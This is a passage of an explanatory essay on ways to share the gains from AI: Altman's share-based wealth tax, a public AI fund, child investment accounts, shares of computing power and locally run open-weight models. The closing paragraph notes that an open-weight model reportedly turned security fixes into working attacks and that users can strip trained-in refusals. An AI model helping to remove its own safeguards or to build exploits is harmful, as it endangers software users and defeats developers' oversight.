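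Legislators had a reason for this, since the state can't spend dividend money on schools or roads. But a simple majority was able to withdraw most of a 34-year-old payment that nearly everyone in the state received. The principal has been much safer, because spending it would require another constitutional amendment.

### Shares instead of payments

Altman proposed a national version in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. The United States would tax large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and private land at 2.5% of its value, payable in cash. A fund would distribute the cash and shares equally among all adults. The land tax would also capture some of the income owners receive because land is scarce.

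Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and expected both to double within a decade, to a total of $160 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that total would raise $4 trillion, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. He lowered this to about $13,500 because the tax would reduce the value of companies and land.

Unlike a tax on profits, this tax would slowly reduce the owners' control as well as their income. If a company pays by issuing new shares, a founder who starts with 60% of it loses his majority after a little over seven years. However, many founders hold shares with extra votes, which could keep them in charge for much longer. A few hundred million people with tiny holdings would also find it hard to act together against one large shareholder.

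Congress could repeal Altman's tax as easily as any other, so he suggested writing the permitted range of rates into the constitution. Congress would find it harder to take back shares that people had already received, because they would be private property. The plan's main drawbacks are that some companies would move abroad to avoid the tax, and that people with valuable land but little income might have to sell it.

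OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which included a proposal for a public wealth fund. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns to every citizen. OpenAI did not specify how governments and companies would provide the initial money. At a return of 4% a year, paying every American adult $1,000 a month would require a fund of about $80 trillion, more than all listed American companies were worth at the end of 2025.

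A public fund would spread income more widely, but it might also concentrate power, because it gives the government a stake in the companies it is supposed to restrain. Officials who relied on the fund's profits would have less reason to break up a monopoly, and whoever ran the fund could use its shareholder votes to influence the companies. Norway avoids much of this problem because its oil fund buys only foreign assets. An American AI fund could hardly do that, since most of the leading companies are American.

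Giving each person their own shares avoids letting officials control so many shareholder votes. The United States has begun to do this on a small scale. A 2025 law gives every American child born from 2025 to 2028 an account with $1,000 from the government, invested in American shares, and families could start adding money in July 2026. If shares return 7% a year, the $1,000 grows to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. If the family also adds the maximum of $5,000 every year, the account grows to more than $170,000, around 50 times as much. The accounts are fairly hard for a government to take back, but they favour children whose parents have money to spare.

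People can also sell their shares. In 1992 the Russian government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many Russians were short of cash and sold their vouchers for very little, and within a few years a small group of businessmen owned much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped a hungry family from selling the only valuable thing it had.

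### Eight minutes a day

On a podcast in 2024, Altman also wondered whether everyone might receive a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away.

Dividing today's total capacity of 44 million H100-equivalents equally among 8.2 billion people would give one chip to about every 185 people. Each person would get only about eight minutes of chip time a day, worth about 26 cents at $2 an hour. If total capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the daily share would reach four or five hours after three years, although the market price of an hour would probably fall as well. The main drawback is that researchers and hospitals would have to buy back time from millions of people.

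Someone with a share of computing power could use it in their own work or sell it, which is an advantage over cash. But the chips would stay in the data centre, and its owner could switch off a troublesome person's share, raise the fee for electricity or refuse to run certain programs. The share would be only as secure as the law that forced the owner to honour it, so in this respect it resembles a cash payment more than a machine the person owns.

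### A copy on one's own disk

A person who has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't need anyone's permission to run it. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* reports a programmer's November 2026 tests of three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop, which needed no internet connection to run them. With its slower reasoning mode turned off, the largest passed 84 of the 87 checks given to all three. The models did routine jobs well, such as pulling data out of text and writing short functions. Only the smallest model took a set of harder tests, and it often made mistakes on them, for instance in finding text that fits a precise pattern.

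The best open-weight models are too big to run on that laptop. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. Even if each took up only half a byte, the model would need about 550 gigabytes of memory, roughly 15 times what the laptop had. A town or a university could buy a large enough machine, but most people would have to rent one. They would still be safer than users of a closed model, because they could move their model to another data centre.

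A downloaded model is harder to take away than any payment. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can delete the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that other people have made. Moonshot can only withhold the next version. If it stopped publishing tomorrow, its users would have a model that was three months behind the leaders in December 2026 and might be two years behind by late 2028. The model would still do everything it does now, so falling behind would matter less to someone using it to run a farm than to someone competing with companies that had newer models. A government could ban such models, but it would have trouble finding the copies.

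A model also can't feed anyone by itself. Someone with no land, tools or wage could ask it about farming and still go hungry. It removes people's dependence on whoever would otherwise supply advice, software or office work, but not their dependence on landowners.

The main risk of publishing a powerful model is misuse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. A company that runs a closed model can watch for such requests and close the account. Nobody can do that once people run the model on their own computers, and governments can't confiscate it from criminals any more than from dissidents. Users can also often remove the refusals the developer trained into it. Developers can test a model before publishing it, leave dangerous material out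 of its training, or wait until defenders have had time to use an equally good one. These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it, and waiting also makes open models lag further behind closed ones.
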